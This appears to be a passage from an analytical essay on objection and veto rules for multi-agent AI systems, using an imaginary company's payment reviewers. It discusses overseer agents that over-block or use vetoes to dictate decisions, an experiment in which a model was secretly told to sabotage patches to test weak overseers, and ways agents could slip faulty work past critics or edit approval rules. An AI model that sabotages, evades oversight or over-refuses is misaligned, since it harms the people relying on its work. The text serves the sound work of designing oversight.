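The Santander rule tests an objection by looking for a verifiable defect in the proposal. Holacracy's tests concern the harm that the proposal would do. They apply to changes in an organisation's roles and policies, so the closest match at the company is the bookkeeping agent's plan to let small payments skip review. Suppose the security reviewer objects that a fraudster could split one large invoice into many small ones. The reviewer has to give a reasonable argument for each of these claims:

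- The change would make the group less able to do its job.
- It would limit a role that the objector represents, even if the objector had no other role.
- The problem would come from the change and does not exist already.
- The harm is certain or, if it is only possible, the group would have no adequate chance to adapt before significant harm occurred.

The first three are easy to argue here, but the fourth depends on the size of the exempt payments and how often somebody checks the totals. If the exemption covers payments under $50 and the checks are weekly, the company would probably notice the trick in time, so the objection looks weak. The objection looks strong if the limit is $5,000 and the checks are quarterly.

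An objection doesn't have to meet these criteria if the proposal would break the constitution itself. An official called the Secretary can rule on whether it would. In other cases, the Facilitator, who runs the process, may ask the objector how the concern meets each criterion. The Facilitator can judge only whether the objector has offered logical reasoning, not whether the argument is accurate or important. This keeps the Facilitator from settling the dispute. The test is probably worse at screening out bad objections from language models than from people, since a model can write a plausible argument in seconds that a concern meets all four criteria, whether or not it does.

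Once an objection passes, both sides have to work on it. The objector must look for an amendment that removes the objection and still solves the proposer's problem. If the Facilitator believes the objector isn't trying in good faith, the objection lapses. The objector can also offer an amended proposal and explain why it should work. If asked, the proposer must then explain why the amended proposal would fail in at least one actual example. If the proposer can't or won't, the original proposal lapses. The objection ends when the objector confirms that the amended proposal no longer raises the objection and the proposer confirms that it still solves the problem.

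For instance, the security reviewer might offer to exempt only suppliers that the company has paid before. The objector's duty to look for an amendment seems the part most worth copying, because an agent that has to suggest a fix can't simply repeat its complaint, and the fix gives the other agents a good idea of what would satisfy the objector.

### Adding objections to the cost of an action

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid the exchange of objections and replies altogether. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, the overseers' concerns simply make an action more expensive. The main agent scores each possible action for usefulness. The options always include a cautious baseline, such as waiting. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, then score the same options. The penalty on an action *a* is

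Δ(*a*) = Σᵢ |*qᵢ*(*a*) − *qᵢ*(*a₀*)|

where *qᵢ* is overseer *i*'s score and *a₀* is the baseline. The system chooses the action with the highest *U*(*a*) − λΔ(*a*), where *U* is the main agent's score and λ is the weight on the penalty.

Suppose the main agent scores paying the supplier now at 8 and holding the payment at 3. The arithmetic reviewer scores both at 7, the budget reviewer scores paying at 6 and holding at 7, and the security reviewer scores paying at 2 and holding at 9. The penalty on paying is 0 + 1 + 7 = 8, so the payment goes out only if 8 − 8λ > 3, or λ < 0.625. If the security reviewer had scored paying at 8, the penalty would be 2 and the payment would go out at any λ below 2.5. A strong objection therefore makes the payment harder to justify but doesn't rule it out.

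Because the formula uses absolute values, an overseer that strongly prefers paying to holding adds as much to the penalty as one that prefers holding just as strongly. The penalty therefore measures how far the overseers think an action departs from the cautious option, which isn't quite the same as how strongly they object to it.

The system sets λ by trial and error. After each action it observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and replaces λ with

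λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the target for the average loss and η is the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a fraudulent payment (ℓ = 1) raises λ by 0.095 and a sound one (ℓ = 0) lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 sound payments to cancel the effect of one fraud.

Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the losses. Let λ̄ be a weight high enough that the system always chooses the baseline, and let λ₀ be the starting weight, which can be at most λ̄ + η. Over the first *n* actions, the average loss is at most

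α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/*n*

If λ̄ is 2.5 and λ₀ is 0, the second term is 26/*n*. The limit is then 31% after 100 payments and 7.6% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, including one chosen by an adversary, but it is loose for a company that makes only a few hundred payments.

The proof also assumes that the baseline never causes a loss, which would be false if the company counted late fees. The overseers' scores for every other action must differ at least slightly from their scores for the baseline, and the system must learn the true loss after each action. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to *D* rounds in learning the loss adds only *D*/*n* to the limit, so it does little harm in the long run. A consistent error in the reported losses is worse because it can add its full size to the limit permanently. For example, if nobody ever discovers a fraud, the system treats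 it as a success and lowers λ.

The limit holds even if the overseers are incompetent. If their scores are nearly random, losses raise λ until the system mostly waits. Better overseers allow more useful work at the same rate of loss. A long run without losses lowers λ and makes risky actions easier to choose, so the company should treat a 5% target as an allowance that the system may use up.

Overman and Bayati tried the method on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that covers 13 kinds of unethical behaviour, including stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the moves. Five overseers running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The loss counted only violations beyond the baseline, which was the option with the fewest. Each setting ran ten times per game, for 100 steps each time.

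| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | *Pendragon Rising*: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |
| 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |

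Violation rates were fairly close to their targets, though slightly above the 5% target in both games. Overman and Bayati suggest that 100 steps were too few for the early excess to wear off. With a 15% target, oversight caused no noticeable loss of reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone* but reduced it by 21% in *Pendragon Rising*.

In the experiment, Sonnet 4.5 played the game and, in separate calls, decided what counted as a violation. Those judgements supplied the losses that adjusted λ and determined the baseline. The experiment therefore shows only that the method can control the rate of violations Sonnet recognises, and a kind of misconduct that Sonnet misses could occur at any rate.

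A second experiment, on 300 real software issues, had more reliable labels because the researchers planted the harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue and, with a probability of one half, was secretly told to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten Haiku 4.5 overseers scored the patches, each with only four random files for context. With a 5% target, the system chose a sabotaged patch for 5.0% of the issues and solved 14.3% of them, compared with 12.0% when it always took the minimal patch. It solved seven more issues but introduced 15 security flaws, a tradeoff few companies would accept. Without oversight, the system solved 29.0% of the issues but chose a sabotaged patch for 55.0%.

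Overman and Bayati also compared the penalty with a majority vote that adjusted the score needed for a "yes" based on past results. The two performed similarly while the share of sabotaged patches stayed constant. When that share jumped from 20% to 80%, the majority vote let through 18.2% and the penalty 6.1%, against a target of 5%. So a penalty may cope better than an adjustable threshold when conditions change suddenly. Neither is much use against a single payment that would ruin the company, because both control an average. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

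### Who decides that an objection has been answered?

Suppose the bookkeeping agent tells the security reviewer that the bank details match those on the supplier's website, and the reviewer replies that a fraudster could have built the website. Somebody now has to decide whether the payment can go ahead, and the need for that decision is the weak point of most soft vetoes. Even a penalty only postpones the problem, because somebody has to decide afterwards which actions caused a loss.

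The Santander rule lets the objector decide whether its objection has been answered, and Holacracy mostly does too. This keeps the others from dismissing an objection with a polite reply, but an objector that is never satisfied has a hard veto in practice. Because language models conform so readily, objectors that give in too easily may be a more common problem. For example, the security reviewer may accept the website as proof just because the other two reviewers did.

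A third party can break the deadlock. Another model could do this cheaply, but it may not do it well. Zaghouani advises against using models to judge whether a statement represents people fairly, and cites a benchmark on mental health questions. In that benchmark, which included 2,000 expert evaluations, model judges consistently overrated models' answers and overlooked safety issues. The finance director is a better choice for a disputed payment, but reviewing 200 objections a week at three minutes each would take ten hours, and an overloaded director may start approving everything.

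A deadline requires no judgement, but the outcome when it expires determines who benefits from stalling. Holacracy allows a group to set a time limit after which it assumes that anyone who hasn't responded has no objection, which is sensible for people who never reply to a proposal. If the company also let payments proceed when nobody had answered an objection in time, the bookkeeping agent could get a payment through by saying nothing. Under the Santander rule, which rejects a proposal when time runs out, the objector can block it the same way. Zaghouani's arrangement moves unresolved disputes to a human, which gives neither side much reason to wait. Agents can exchange 20 messages in a minute, but the deadline should be long enough for the check that somebody needs to make, such as phoning a supplier who may not answer until Monday.

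A combination would probably work better than any of these alone. When the security reviewer objects, it could state what would resolve the objection, such as a phone call to the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice. A clerk can easily check whether anyone has made that call, and looking at the website doesn't count. If the reviewer's condition is unreasonable, or the two sides still disagree after one exchange, the finance director decides by a set time and gives a written reason. The payment stays on hold until the director decides.

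Some sound objections don't fit this procedure, because a reviewer can notice that an invoice looks wrong without knowing what would correct it. The finance director may also have promised the supplier quick payment, and may accept a weak answer to keep that promise. If the account belongs to a stranger, the company will have delayed the payment by a day and still lost the money. Some designers would therefore give certain reviewers a veto that no amount of support for the action can override.

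## Giving some agents a veto that no majority can outweigh

A hard veto is usually too strong for an ordinary invoice, because holding the payment while someone checks it by phone works better than blocking it. A hard veto would therefore have to be justified by actions with much worse outcomes.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent wants to give a contractor's software full access to the company's bank account, and a mistake would cost $99,900, enough to close the company. If a wrong block still costs $100, blocking makes sense whenever the chance of disaster is above 100/(100 + 99,900), or 0.1%. Nobody can estimate such a small risk reliably, so the reviewers might never agree on whether it is 0.05% or 0.5%. The calculation also assumes that later gains could offset the loss, which is true of a $900 loss but not of one that closes the company and ends its earnings.

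One response is to rank the goals instead of trading them against each other. In Ali's test tasks, an option's benefits count only if it satisfies a protected constraint. Ali suggests that where breaking the constraint endangers safety, a narrow power to stop violations can be worth having even if it makes the average result worse.

### What an average hides

The other argument for a hard veto is that one reviewer may know something the others don't. Suppose the three reviewers score the supplier payment from 0 to 10, and the gate lets it through if the average is at least 6. The arithmetic reviewer gives it 9 because the sums are right, and the budget reviewer gives it 9 because there is enough money. The security reviewer gives it 2 because the account may belong to a stranger. The average is about 6.7, so the gate lets the payment through.

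| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 6 | (9 + 9 + 2)/3 = 6.7 | Payment goes out |
| Majority of reviewers approve | 2 of 3 | Payment goes out |
| Security reviewer vetoes at 3 or below | 2 is below 3 | Payment stops |

Scores of 7, 7 and 6 would produce the same average without any reviewer having a serious objection. Even if the security reviewer gave the payment a 0, the average would be exactly 6 and the money would still go out. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would make the objection count for even less, since eight 9s and a 0 average 8.

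The average is misleading because the reviewers answered different questions. The two 9s were for correct arithmetic, which is no evidence about who owns the bank account, so they shouldn't reassure anyone about fraud.

Blocking any action that a reviewer scores 3 or below would also stop this payment, but it would give every reviewer a veto over everything. In the Santander trial, none of the six proposals passed under that kind of rule, while all six passed under averaging. To avoid such deadlock, a company has to reserve vetoes for a few reviewers and limit each veto to the subject its holder understands.

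### Do groups of models listen to their specialists?

Language models often dilute a specialist's view even when no formula requires it. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four models that talked for four rounds and then took a majority vote. In one task, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and one member received NASA's reasoning for the correct ranking. The teams made 79% more error than that expert did alone, and 82% more when the researchers told everyone who the expert was.

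In one conversation, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because the spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent agreed that the expert's points were valid but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more tended to do worse, and so did larger teams.

Those teams used two small models that are now old, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The problem was milder when stronger models answered standard test questions. Pappu and colleagues report that teams that didn't know who the expert was fell up to 41.1% short of the score they could have reached by always following the member best placed to answer. When the researchers identified the expert for each question, which is more help than any real team gets, the largest gap was about 24%, and the teams beat their best single member on four of the five tests.

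So a company that knows which reviewer understands bank fraud shouldn't count on discussion to give that reviewer enough influence. But compromise can also protect a team from a bad member. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results barely got worse. A hard veto gives up this protection, because the other agents can't override a "no" from a security reviewer that an attacker controls.

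Models also tend to approve bad work when they judge it separately. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues asked 14 models to judge feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, while a rule that let any four models reject an item caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Similarly, in *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark based on 340 law exams, the best way to combine AI graders was to take the lowest score that any of them gave.

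These results suggest that a minority of critical judges deserves more weight than a majority vote gives it, but they don't make a strong case for giving those judges a veto. About 7.5% of the feedback in the study by Jain and colleagues was invalid. Out of 1,000 items, the four-vote rule would reject about 23 of the 75 invalid ones and 42 of the 925 valid ones, so nearly two-thirds of its rejections would be wrong. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold. A company would need a set of its own decisions with known outcomes to find its own threshold.

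### How a team of rivals works

Isotopes AI, whose agents do financial analysis for customers, has published a detailed account of hard vetoes in daily use. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of more than 50 agents in which no agent can approve what it wrote.

Before any work starts, a planner turns the user's request into steps and writes the criteria for a successful result. The user then approves both. Writers produce code, executors run it on the real data, and critics compare the results with the criteria. Separate critics review plans, code, charts and final outputs. Each can reject work in its own field, and approvals from other agents can't override the rejection. Writers and critics run on models from different companies, so they are less likely to share blind spots.

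When the criteria are fixed in advance, a writer can't decide that a half-finished table is good enough, and a critic has less room to invent a new requirement on the fifth attempt.

After a rejection, the same small team tries again without changing the plan. If it keeps failing, the user has to reconsider the plan. A breach of a security or compliance rule goes to the user immediately, as does a conflict between critics that the system can't settle. No such conflict occurred in the sessions the researchers studied, because the critics judged different things.

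In one example, which is close to the imaginary company's own work, the system had to match nine invoices from three suppliers against a list of expenses. The code critic noticed that the program had not extracted the invoice numbers from the healthcare bills, the dates from the telecoms bills or the totals from the cloud-computing bills. Without a critic, the program would have finished normally and produced a neat table with these fields missing. The writers needed four attempts to fix the healthcare bills and two each for the telecoms and cloud-computing bills. The system matched eight of the nine invoices in 12.8 minutes and correctly marked the ninth as awaiting payment.

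### What happened in 522 sessions

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues counted how far each of 522 customer sessions got before somebody was satisfied.

| Stage | Sessions that reached it | Sessions resolved there |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 522 | 130 |
| Inner critics (code and charts) | 392 | 344 |
| Output critic | 48 | 7 |
| User | 41 | 0 (users rejected all 41) |

Critics resolved 351 of the 392 sessions that needed intervention, or 89.5%, slightly below the "over 90%" in the paper's abstract. The paper's 92.1% success rate includes the 130 sessions in which the critics had nothing to fix. The code critic resolved 337 of the 351 sessions.

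These are a company's figures about its own product, and they depend on counting every rejection as a caught error. Critics can also reject good work. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure these false blocks because they had no independent check on the rejected versions. They expect good work to pass on a later attempt, but even if it does, the customer pays for an unnecessary attempt.

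User acceptance is also a poor substitute for correctness. In a separate test with a known answer, the system was wrong in 2 of 20 trials. A customer who didn't know the answer might easily have accepted the two wrong results.

A writer can also get bad work approved by resubmitting until a critic misses the fault. Suppose a critic catches a faulty version 80% of the time, and a writer submits seven versions that are all faulty. If the critic's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%. In the study, 109 sessions took six or more extra rounds. Some of those writers may have fixed the problem, while others may have found a version that the critic didn't catch. Limiting retries would help, and so would giving the critic its earlier objections to check against each new version.

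Retries took 38.6% of the credits that customers spent on the 392 sessions, adding about 63% to the cost of the first attempts. They also took 21.8% of the processing time. The 109 longest sessions accounted for 68% of the retry credits. These figures exclude the critics' first inspection of each piece of work, so they understate the full cost of having critics.

The company also compared the system with a single model on one reconciliation task. The single model was right in 6 of 10 trials and took one or two minutes, while the team was right in 18 of 20 and took about four minutes. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good systems would show a gap this large about 14% of the time. When the researchers asked the single model to verify five of its correct answers, it changed three to wrong ones. This is some evidence for separating writers from critics, although five trials are very few.

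None of this isolates the effect of the veto. The team also planned more, used several kinds of model, and switched to a more capable writer after a rejection, and that switch alone might have fixed many of the errors. A better test would give one group of writers the critics' comments as advice and make the same comments binding on another group. If the writers followed good advice anyway, the veto would add little except protection against the occasional writer that ignored it.

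Local retries also work only for faults that the writing agent can fix. The bookkeeping agent can find a missing invoice number, but it can't establish who owns a bank account by rewriting the payment request. If the security reviewer vetoes the payment because the account's ownership is unconfirmed, a retry just lets the bookkeeping agent make the same request sound better, so the case should go to someone who can phone the supplier.

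### Attaching the veto to an office

A code critic in the Isotopes system keeps its veto when the company changes the model behind it, which makes the veto institutional. The more developed argument for institutional vetoes concerns people. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes that universities and other human research institutions should be able to stop harmful military and surveillance uses of AI research. The proposal does not give any AI agent a veto.

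One argument for a veto is that AI researchers already produce plenty of ethics statements and risk assessments, but these give nobody the authority to stop anything. Researchers, universities, funders and buyers can all blame one another when harm occurs. A university that turns down military money alone loses out to one that accepts it. Writing an ethics statement can even make matters worse, if people feel they have dealt with a danger by documenting it. Critics make much the same complaint about logs that nobody has to respond to.

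Sahoo and colleagues illustrate the argument with a small model. If *n* people share responsibility and each coordinates with the next with probability *α*, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

*ρ* = *α*ⁿ⁻¹/*n*

With the default values of *n* = 6 and *α* = 0.95, *ρ* is about 13%. With a veto, *ρ* is set to 100% by assumption, so the model can't be evidence that vetoes work.

The veto is meant to cover the transfer and deployment of research, but not inquiry or publication. For instance, a committee could refuse a licence or a deployment contract if it found a credible risk of any harm on a list drawn up beforehand. The list includes autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, mass surveillance of political opponents or ethnic minorities, and breaches of international humanitarian law.

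But Sahoo and colleagues exceed these limits themselves. Their sample conditions for research grants require a committee to review some work before publication, and they suggest that institutions could have vetted individual papers on facial recognition. If a veto's scope can grow within the proposal for it, it will probably grow in practice too.

### What the nuclear and biomedical precedents show

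Nuclear non-proliferation, which Sahoo and colleagues use as a precedent, is a weak example of a veto. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, tracks material and can decline to certify that a state has complied with its obligations, but it cannot impose sanctions. It refers violations to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can use its veto to protect itself or an ally. States can also leave the treaty, as North Korea did in 2003.

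Sahoo and colleagues still count the arrangement as a partial success, because nine states have nuclear weapons today, whereas some models predicted 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s. The inspectors may have contributed to that result, but they had no hard veto. The closest equivalent at the company is a reviewer that inspects payments and reports bad ones to someone else.

Boards that review research on human subjects are a better match. The United States strengthened its rules after the Tuskegee study was exposed in 1972. The Public Health Service had left African American men with syphilis untreated for decades, even after penicillin became available. A covered study now can't begin without a board's approval, and the board can also intervene once the study is under way. Its authority covers risks to the participants but not later uses of the results.

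Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), these boards must also state their reasons in writing when they reject a study and let the researcher respond in person or in writing. The Food and Drug Administration's rule in the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations, requires the same.

Sahoo and colleagues credit the boards with making abuses like the Tuskegee study rare, though they acknowledge that some boards lack expertise or serve their institutions' interests. The paper doesn't estimate how many worthwhile studies the boards have stopped or delayed. As with the Isotopes figures, the veto's benefits are easier to see than its false blocks.

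### Appeals, conditions and expiry

Sahoo and colleagues recognise that officials could use a veto to suppress research they dislike, and much of their proposal is about preventing this. In their sample charter, the committee consists of three researchers, two specialists in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. A veto needs five of the eight votes within 30 days. The committee records the risk it has found and publishes its decision. The researcher can appeal to a separate board, which can reverse the veto if it finds a procedural or factual error.

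A veto can include conditions for lifting it, and the committee reconsiders every veto once a year. Committee members serve fixed terms, and the rules forbid their institution from punishing them for a decision.

Three of these details would cause trouble in a company run by agents, and perhaps in a university too. The five-vote requirement brings back the problem with majorities. The two community representatives can't block anything by themselves, even though Sahoo and colleagues argue elsewhere that the communities most at risk should be able to block projects. A company that wants to protect its security reviewer's judgement shouldn't make that reviewer win a vote among other reviewers first.

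The sample procedure for accepting grants also gives permission if the committee reaches no decision within 30 days. As with the deadlines for soft vetoes, this lets anyone who can delay the committee defeat it.

A veto under the annual review lasts until the committee decides to lift it, although Sahoo and colleagues call the review a sunset provision. A stricter rule would end the veto on a fixed date unless the reviewer renewed it with current evidence. If the action is irreversible, the proposal should then go back for a new review instead of the money being released automatically.

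Other parts of the proposal carry over to agents with some adjustment. A company can retaliate against a model by replacing it or rewriting its instructions until it stops objecting, so no one whose proposals the model reviews should be able to choose or change it. Diversity also needs more care, because three copies of one model don't provide three independent opinions, even in different roles. An agent can't answer to the people who appointed it as a human committee member can, so a named person at the company should be accountable for giving the agent a veto and for leaving it in place.

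### Preventing the veto-holder from running the company

If the security reviewer can stop any payment and nobody can outvote it, it may be able to dictate what the other agents do. This is a serious objection to an unlimited veto, but a much weaker one if the veto has a narrow scope, requires stated grounds, can be appealed and comes with no power to propose or carry out actions.

A narrow scope could let the security reviewer veto payments into unconfirmed accounts and changes to the approval rules, but not draft reports, salaries or the choice of supplier. Someone other than the reviewer should define the scope, in terms that a program can check, because a reviewer that decides what counts as a security matter could extend its veto to almost any decision.

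If a veto requires stated grounds, the reviewer has to identify which of the listed dangers it has found. The gate only has to check that the veto comes from the right role and includes a reason code from the list. The full explanation can be left for an appeal. Where a fixed rule can detect the danger, the company may not need a reviewer's judgement.

Ali's evidence gate combines a narrow scope with stated grounds. One experiment tested it on 192 proposals that the models wrote themselves, only 12 of which were correct. When the two reviewers had broad power to replace proposals, they made 11 of the 12 correct ones wrong and corrected eight wrong ones. Under the gate, they made none wrong but corrected only one. Ali also warns that a gate will protect the wrong goal if its rule is incomplete. If nobody listed "a real supplier whose email account a thief controls" among the grounds, the security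 reviewer might be unable to stop the payment.

An appeal lets the company correct a mistaken veto without letting a majority overrule a sound one. The appellant has to show that the reviewer got a fact wrong, went beyond its scope or ignored the procedure. A record of a phone call to the supplier would count as evidence, but the number of agents who oppose the veto would not, so the veto remains a hard one. A human who neither proposed nor approved the payment should hear the appeal.

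Finally, a reviewer that can't propose or execute anything can't redirect the money. Ali's reviewers could replace proposals, and sometimes did harm by doing so. When Mistral could choose whether to intervene, it replaced 5 of 48 permissible but second-best proposals with ones that broke the constraint. A reviewer with only a veto might have blocked some of the permissible proposals unnecessarily, but it couldn't have replaced them with worse ones.

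An agent that can only refuse may still use its veto to control decisions that belong to others. For example, the security reviewer might keep rejecting payments until the company chooses the supplier the reviewer prefers. To prevent this, the reviewer's conditions for approval should specify the evidence that would remove the danger, such as proof of who owns the account, and leave the choice of supplier to others. A veto can also cause harm directly, such as when it delays salaries or an urgent security fix. The same reviewer may therefore need a hard veto over one kind of action and much less power over another.

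## Setting the force of an objection by the kind of action and the role of the objector

Suppose the imaginary company let any objection from any reviewer hold any action for a day. A complaint about the margins of a draft report would then have the same force as a warning that the bookkeeping agent is about to erase last year's accounts along with the backups. A day is too long to hold a report over its margins, and it is poor protection for the accounts, which would be erased a day later if nobody acted on the warning.

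The rule would also ignore who is objecting, so a formatting agent, which only lays out reports, would have as much power over payments as the security reviewer. A better rule considers both the action and the objector.

### Deriving the stopping threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *C* the cost of wrongly stopping a sound action, and *L* the loss from letting a harmful one through. Stopping the action costs *C* if it was sound, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Letting it through costs *L* if it was harmful, so the expected cost is *pL*. Stopping is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

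*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

This is where the 10% figure for the disputed invoice came from. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *C*. With *C* = 1, it is 50% when *L* = 1, 10% when *L* = 9 and 1% when *L* = 99. Those might be reasonable figures for a draft report, a supplier payment and the deletion of the accounts, respectively.

A company that used a 10% threshold for every action would stop too few deletions and too many drafts. If a deletion had a 9% chance of destroying the accounts, the company would allow it and accept an expected loss of 0.09 × 99, or 8.9, when stopping it would have meant an expected loss of 0.91. If a draft had an 11% chance of containing an error, the company would stop it, accepting an expected loss of 0.89 to avoid one of 0.11.

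*C* also varies. Stopping a draft wastes a few minutes, but stopping the payroll leaves the staff without wages, so the threshold for stopping salaries should be higher than for stopping a supplier payment of the same size.

The objector's role affects how much an objection should change the estimate of *p*. Suppose 1% of new suppliers are frauds, and the security reviewer objects to 60% of the frauds and 5% of the honest suppliers. Out of 10,000 new suppliers, it would object to 60 of the 100 frauds and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Its objection therefore raises the chance of fraud from 1% to 10.8%, just enough to stop a payment with a 10% threshold. The formatting agent can't tell a fraud from an honest supplier. If it objects to 5% of each, its objection leaves the chance of fraud at 1%. These rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own reviewers.

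### When to hold an action and when to require approval

A short delay changes the calculation because it costs less than stopping the action. Let *d* be the cost of the delay and *q* the share of harmful actions that a check during the delay would expose. Holding the action is better than letting it through when *pqL* > *d*, or

*p* > *d*/(*qL*)

For the invoice, the delay cost $20 and a phone call exposed nine frauds in ten, so the threshold for holding the payment is 20/(0.9 × 900), or about 2.5%, a quarter of the threshold for stopping it. Holding remains the best choice until the chance of fraud reaches (*C* − *d*)/(*C* + (1 − *q*)*L*), which here is 80/190, or 42%. Above that, stopping the payment outright is cheaper because the phone call misses one fraud in ten.

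Holding the payment is useful only if the delay is cheap, though. If a hold cost $90, it would never be the best choice, because stopping the payment would be cheaper whenever suspicion was high enough to justify a hold.

When the stakes are very high, actions should stay on hold until someone approves them. Suppose *L* is 999 times *C*, so the stopping threshold is 0.1%, and one proposed deletion in 200 is a mistake. Every deletion is then above the threshold before anyone has looked at it. If only a veto can stop a deletion, it goes ahead when the reviewer has crashed, has too much to read or doesn't notice the problem. Requiring approval keeps it on hold in all of these cases.

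An approval also has to be strong enough evidence that a deletion is sound. To lower the odds of a mistake from 1:199 to 1:999, a reviewer must be about five times as likely to approve a sound deletion as a mistaken one. A reviewer that approves 95% of sound deletions and 30% of mistaken ones is only about three times as likely. Requiring approval from two such reviewers would raise the ratio to about ten if their errors were independent, but two copies of the same model are likely to share errors.

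*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a model, AAM/5C, that grades permissions in much this way. It is designed for large organisations that let agents run parts of their computer systems. Agents can carry out acts of low or moderate criticality under an advance permission that has a narrow scope, a quota and a short expiry. Acts of high criticality, such as those with financial effects, need a fresh decision every time. Irreversible acts need a human's approval whatever their criticality. If the component that makes these decisions is offline, high-criticality and irreversible acts stay blocked. Goujon reports no empirical results for the model.

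Goujon also suggests different error limits for different sectors. A real-time healthcare system should refuse more than 99.9% of undesirable acts and less than 0.05% of legitimate ones. For office administration, the targets are 99% and 2%. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once, because a lower threshold stops more legitimate acts as well as more undesirable ones. The healthcare system would therefore need better checks as well as a stricter rule.

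### A table for the company's accounts

The company can do this arithmetic in advance and turn the results into fixed rules. The amounts below are illustrative.

| Action class | If nobody objects | Formatting agent objects | Budget reviewer objects | Security reviewer objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an internal report | Goes ahead | Send back once | Record only | Record only |
| Correct a record, keeping the old version | Goes ahead | Record only | Record only | Hold for a day |
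| Pay salaries | Goes ahead | Record only | Record and alert the finance director | Hold only payments to changed accounts |
| Pay a new supplier, up to $10,000 | Goes ahead | Record only | Hold until the finance director decides | Hold until someone confirms who owns the account |
| Pay a new supplier, over $10,000 | Waits for the finance director | Record only | Hold until the finance director answers | Veto |
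| Delete records permanently | Waits for two human signatures | Record only | Both signatories must answer | Veto |
| Loosen an approval rule | Waits for two human signatures | Record only | Both signatories must answer | Veto |
| Tighten an approval rule | One authorised human can apply it at once | Record only | Review afterwards | Review afterwards |

The formatting agent has more power over a draft report than the security reviewer does, because layout is its only area of expertise. Each agent's power depends on its role's subject, so nobody has to rank the agents by importance.

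When several reviewers object, the gate applies the strongest effect among them. It doesn't add the objections together, because then three agents with no knowledge of fraud could jointly veto payments. The gate needs only the action class, the role and the signal to find the right cell, so it remains content-blind. An action that fits no row should wait for a human, and the gate should only record a new agent's objections until someone decides what other effect they should have.

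### Changing the rules

Changing an approval rule needs its own class because a bad rule affects every later action it covers. If exempting small payments from review let through one extra fraudulent $900 payment a month, the company would lose $10,800 a year, even though no single payment would look serious. An agent that could edit the table could also delete the security reviewer's veto.

In the AAM/5C model, agents can't write to the rule store. A person called the Policy Engineer drafts each change. Two other people, the Intent Architect and the Policy Auditor, must sign it, and a separate authority then seals it with a cryptographic key. The Policy Engineer can't also be the auditor for the same set of rules.

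A change that gives agents more freedom, such as a higher payment limit or a new kind of permitted act, needs both signatures before it takes effect. Either signatory acting alone can restrict the agents immediately and notify others afterwards. These immediate restrictions can only use powers that the signed rules already provide, such as lowering a limit or revoking a permission. The ordinary process, including both signatures, then confirms them. Goujon argues that this is safe because refusing an act by default creates no new security risk.

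However, it can create other risks. For example, lowering the payment limit to zero on payday causes no security breach but stops everyone from being paid. The company could make emergency restrictions expire after a few days unless the second person signs, and sooner if they affect essential payments.

Some changes also loosen one thing while tightening another. Removing the security reviewer's veto reduces that agent's power, but it makes payments easier. The company should therefore treat a change as loosening if it could let through any action the old rules would have stopped.

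Requiring two signatures also doesn't stop every attacker. Goujon lists an insider who signs a malicious rule with a legitimate key as a threat without a strong technical countermeasure, because the enforcing software can't distinguish that rule from a legitimate one. Requiring a second signatory means the insider needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. An attacker could also corrupt the component that applies the rules, or the components that supply its facts, without changing the rules.

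### How Apache projects vote

Human organisations already use graded rules like these. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source software projects, gives a "no" vote different effects depending on the decision. Procedural questions pass by simple majority. A code change normally needs three votes in favour and none against, and one qualified "no" is a veto that stands until the voter withdraws it. Releasing a finished version needs at least three binding votes in favour and more in favour than against, and nobody can veto it.

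A veto counts only if it comes with a technical justification showing why the change is bad, for example that it opens a security hole or slows the software down.

A vote's force also depends on the voter's role. Members of a project's management committee have binding votes, while other participants' votes are usually only advisory. The rules vary by project. In Apache Flink, only active committers, who have the right to change the code, have binding votes on technical decisions, and only active committee members have binding votes on committee decisions.

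The rules allow a veto over a code change but not over a release, even though a code change is fairly easy to undo and a release is hard to recall once people have downloaded it. This is probably because wrongly blocking a release does more harm. A blocked change delays one piece of work, which its author can revise, while a blocked release holds up everybody's work, including changes that were open to veto and went through. So *C* is much larger for a release, and that raises the threshold. In practice, the community will generally cancel a release vote if someone finds a serious problem, although the final decision usually lies with the person managing the release.

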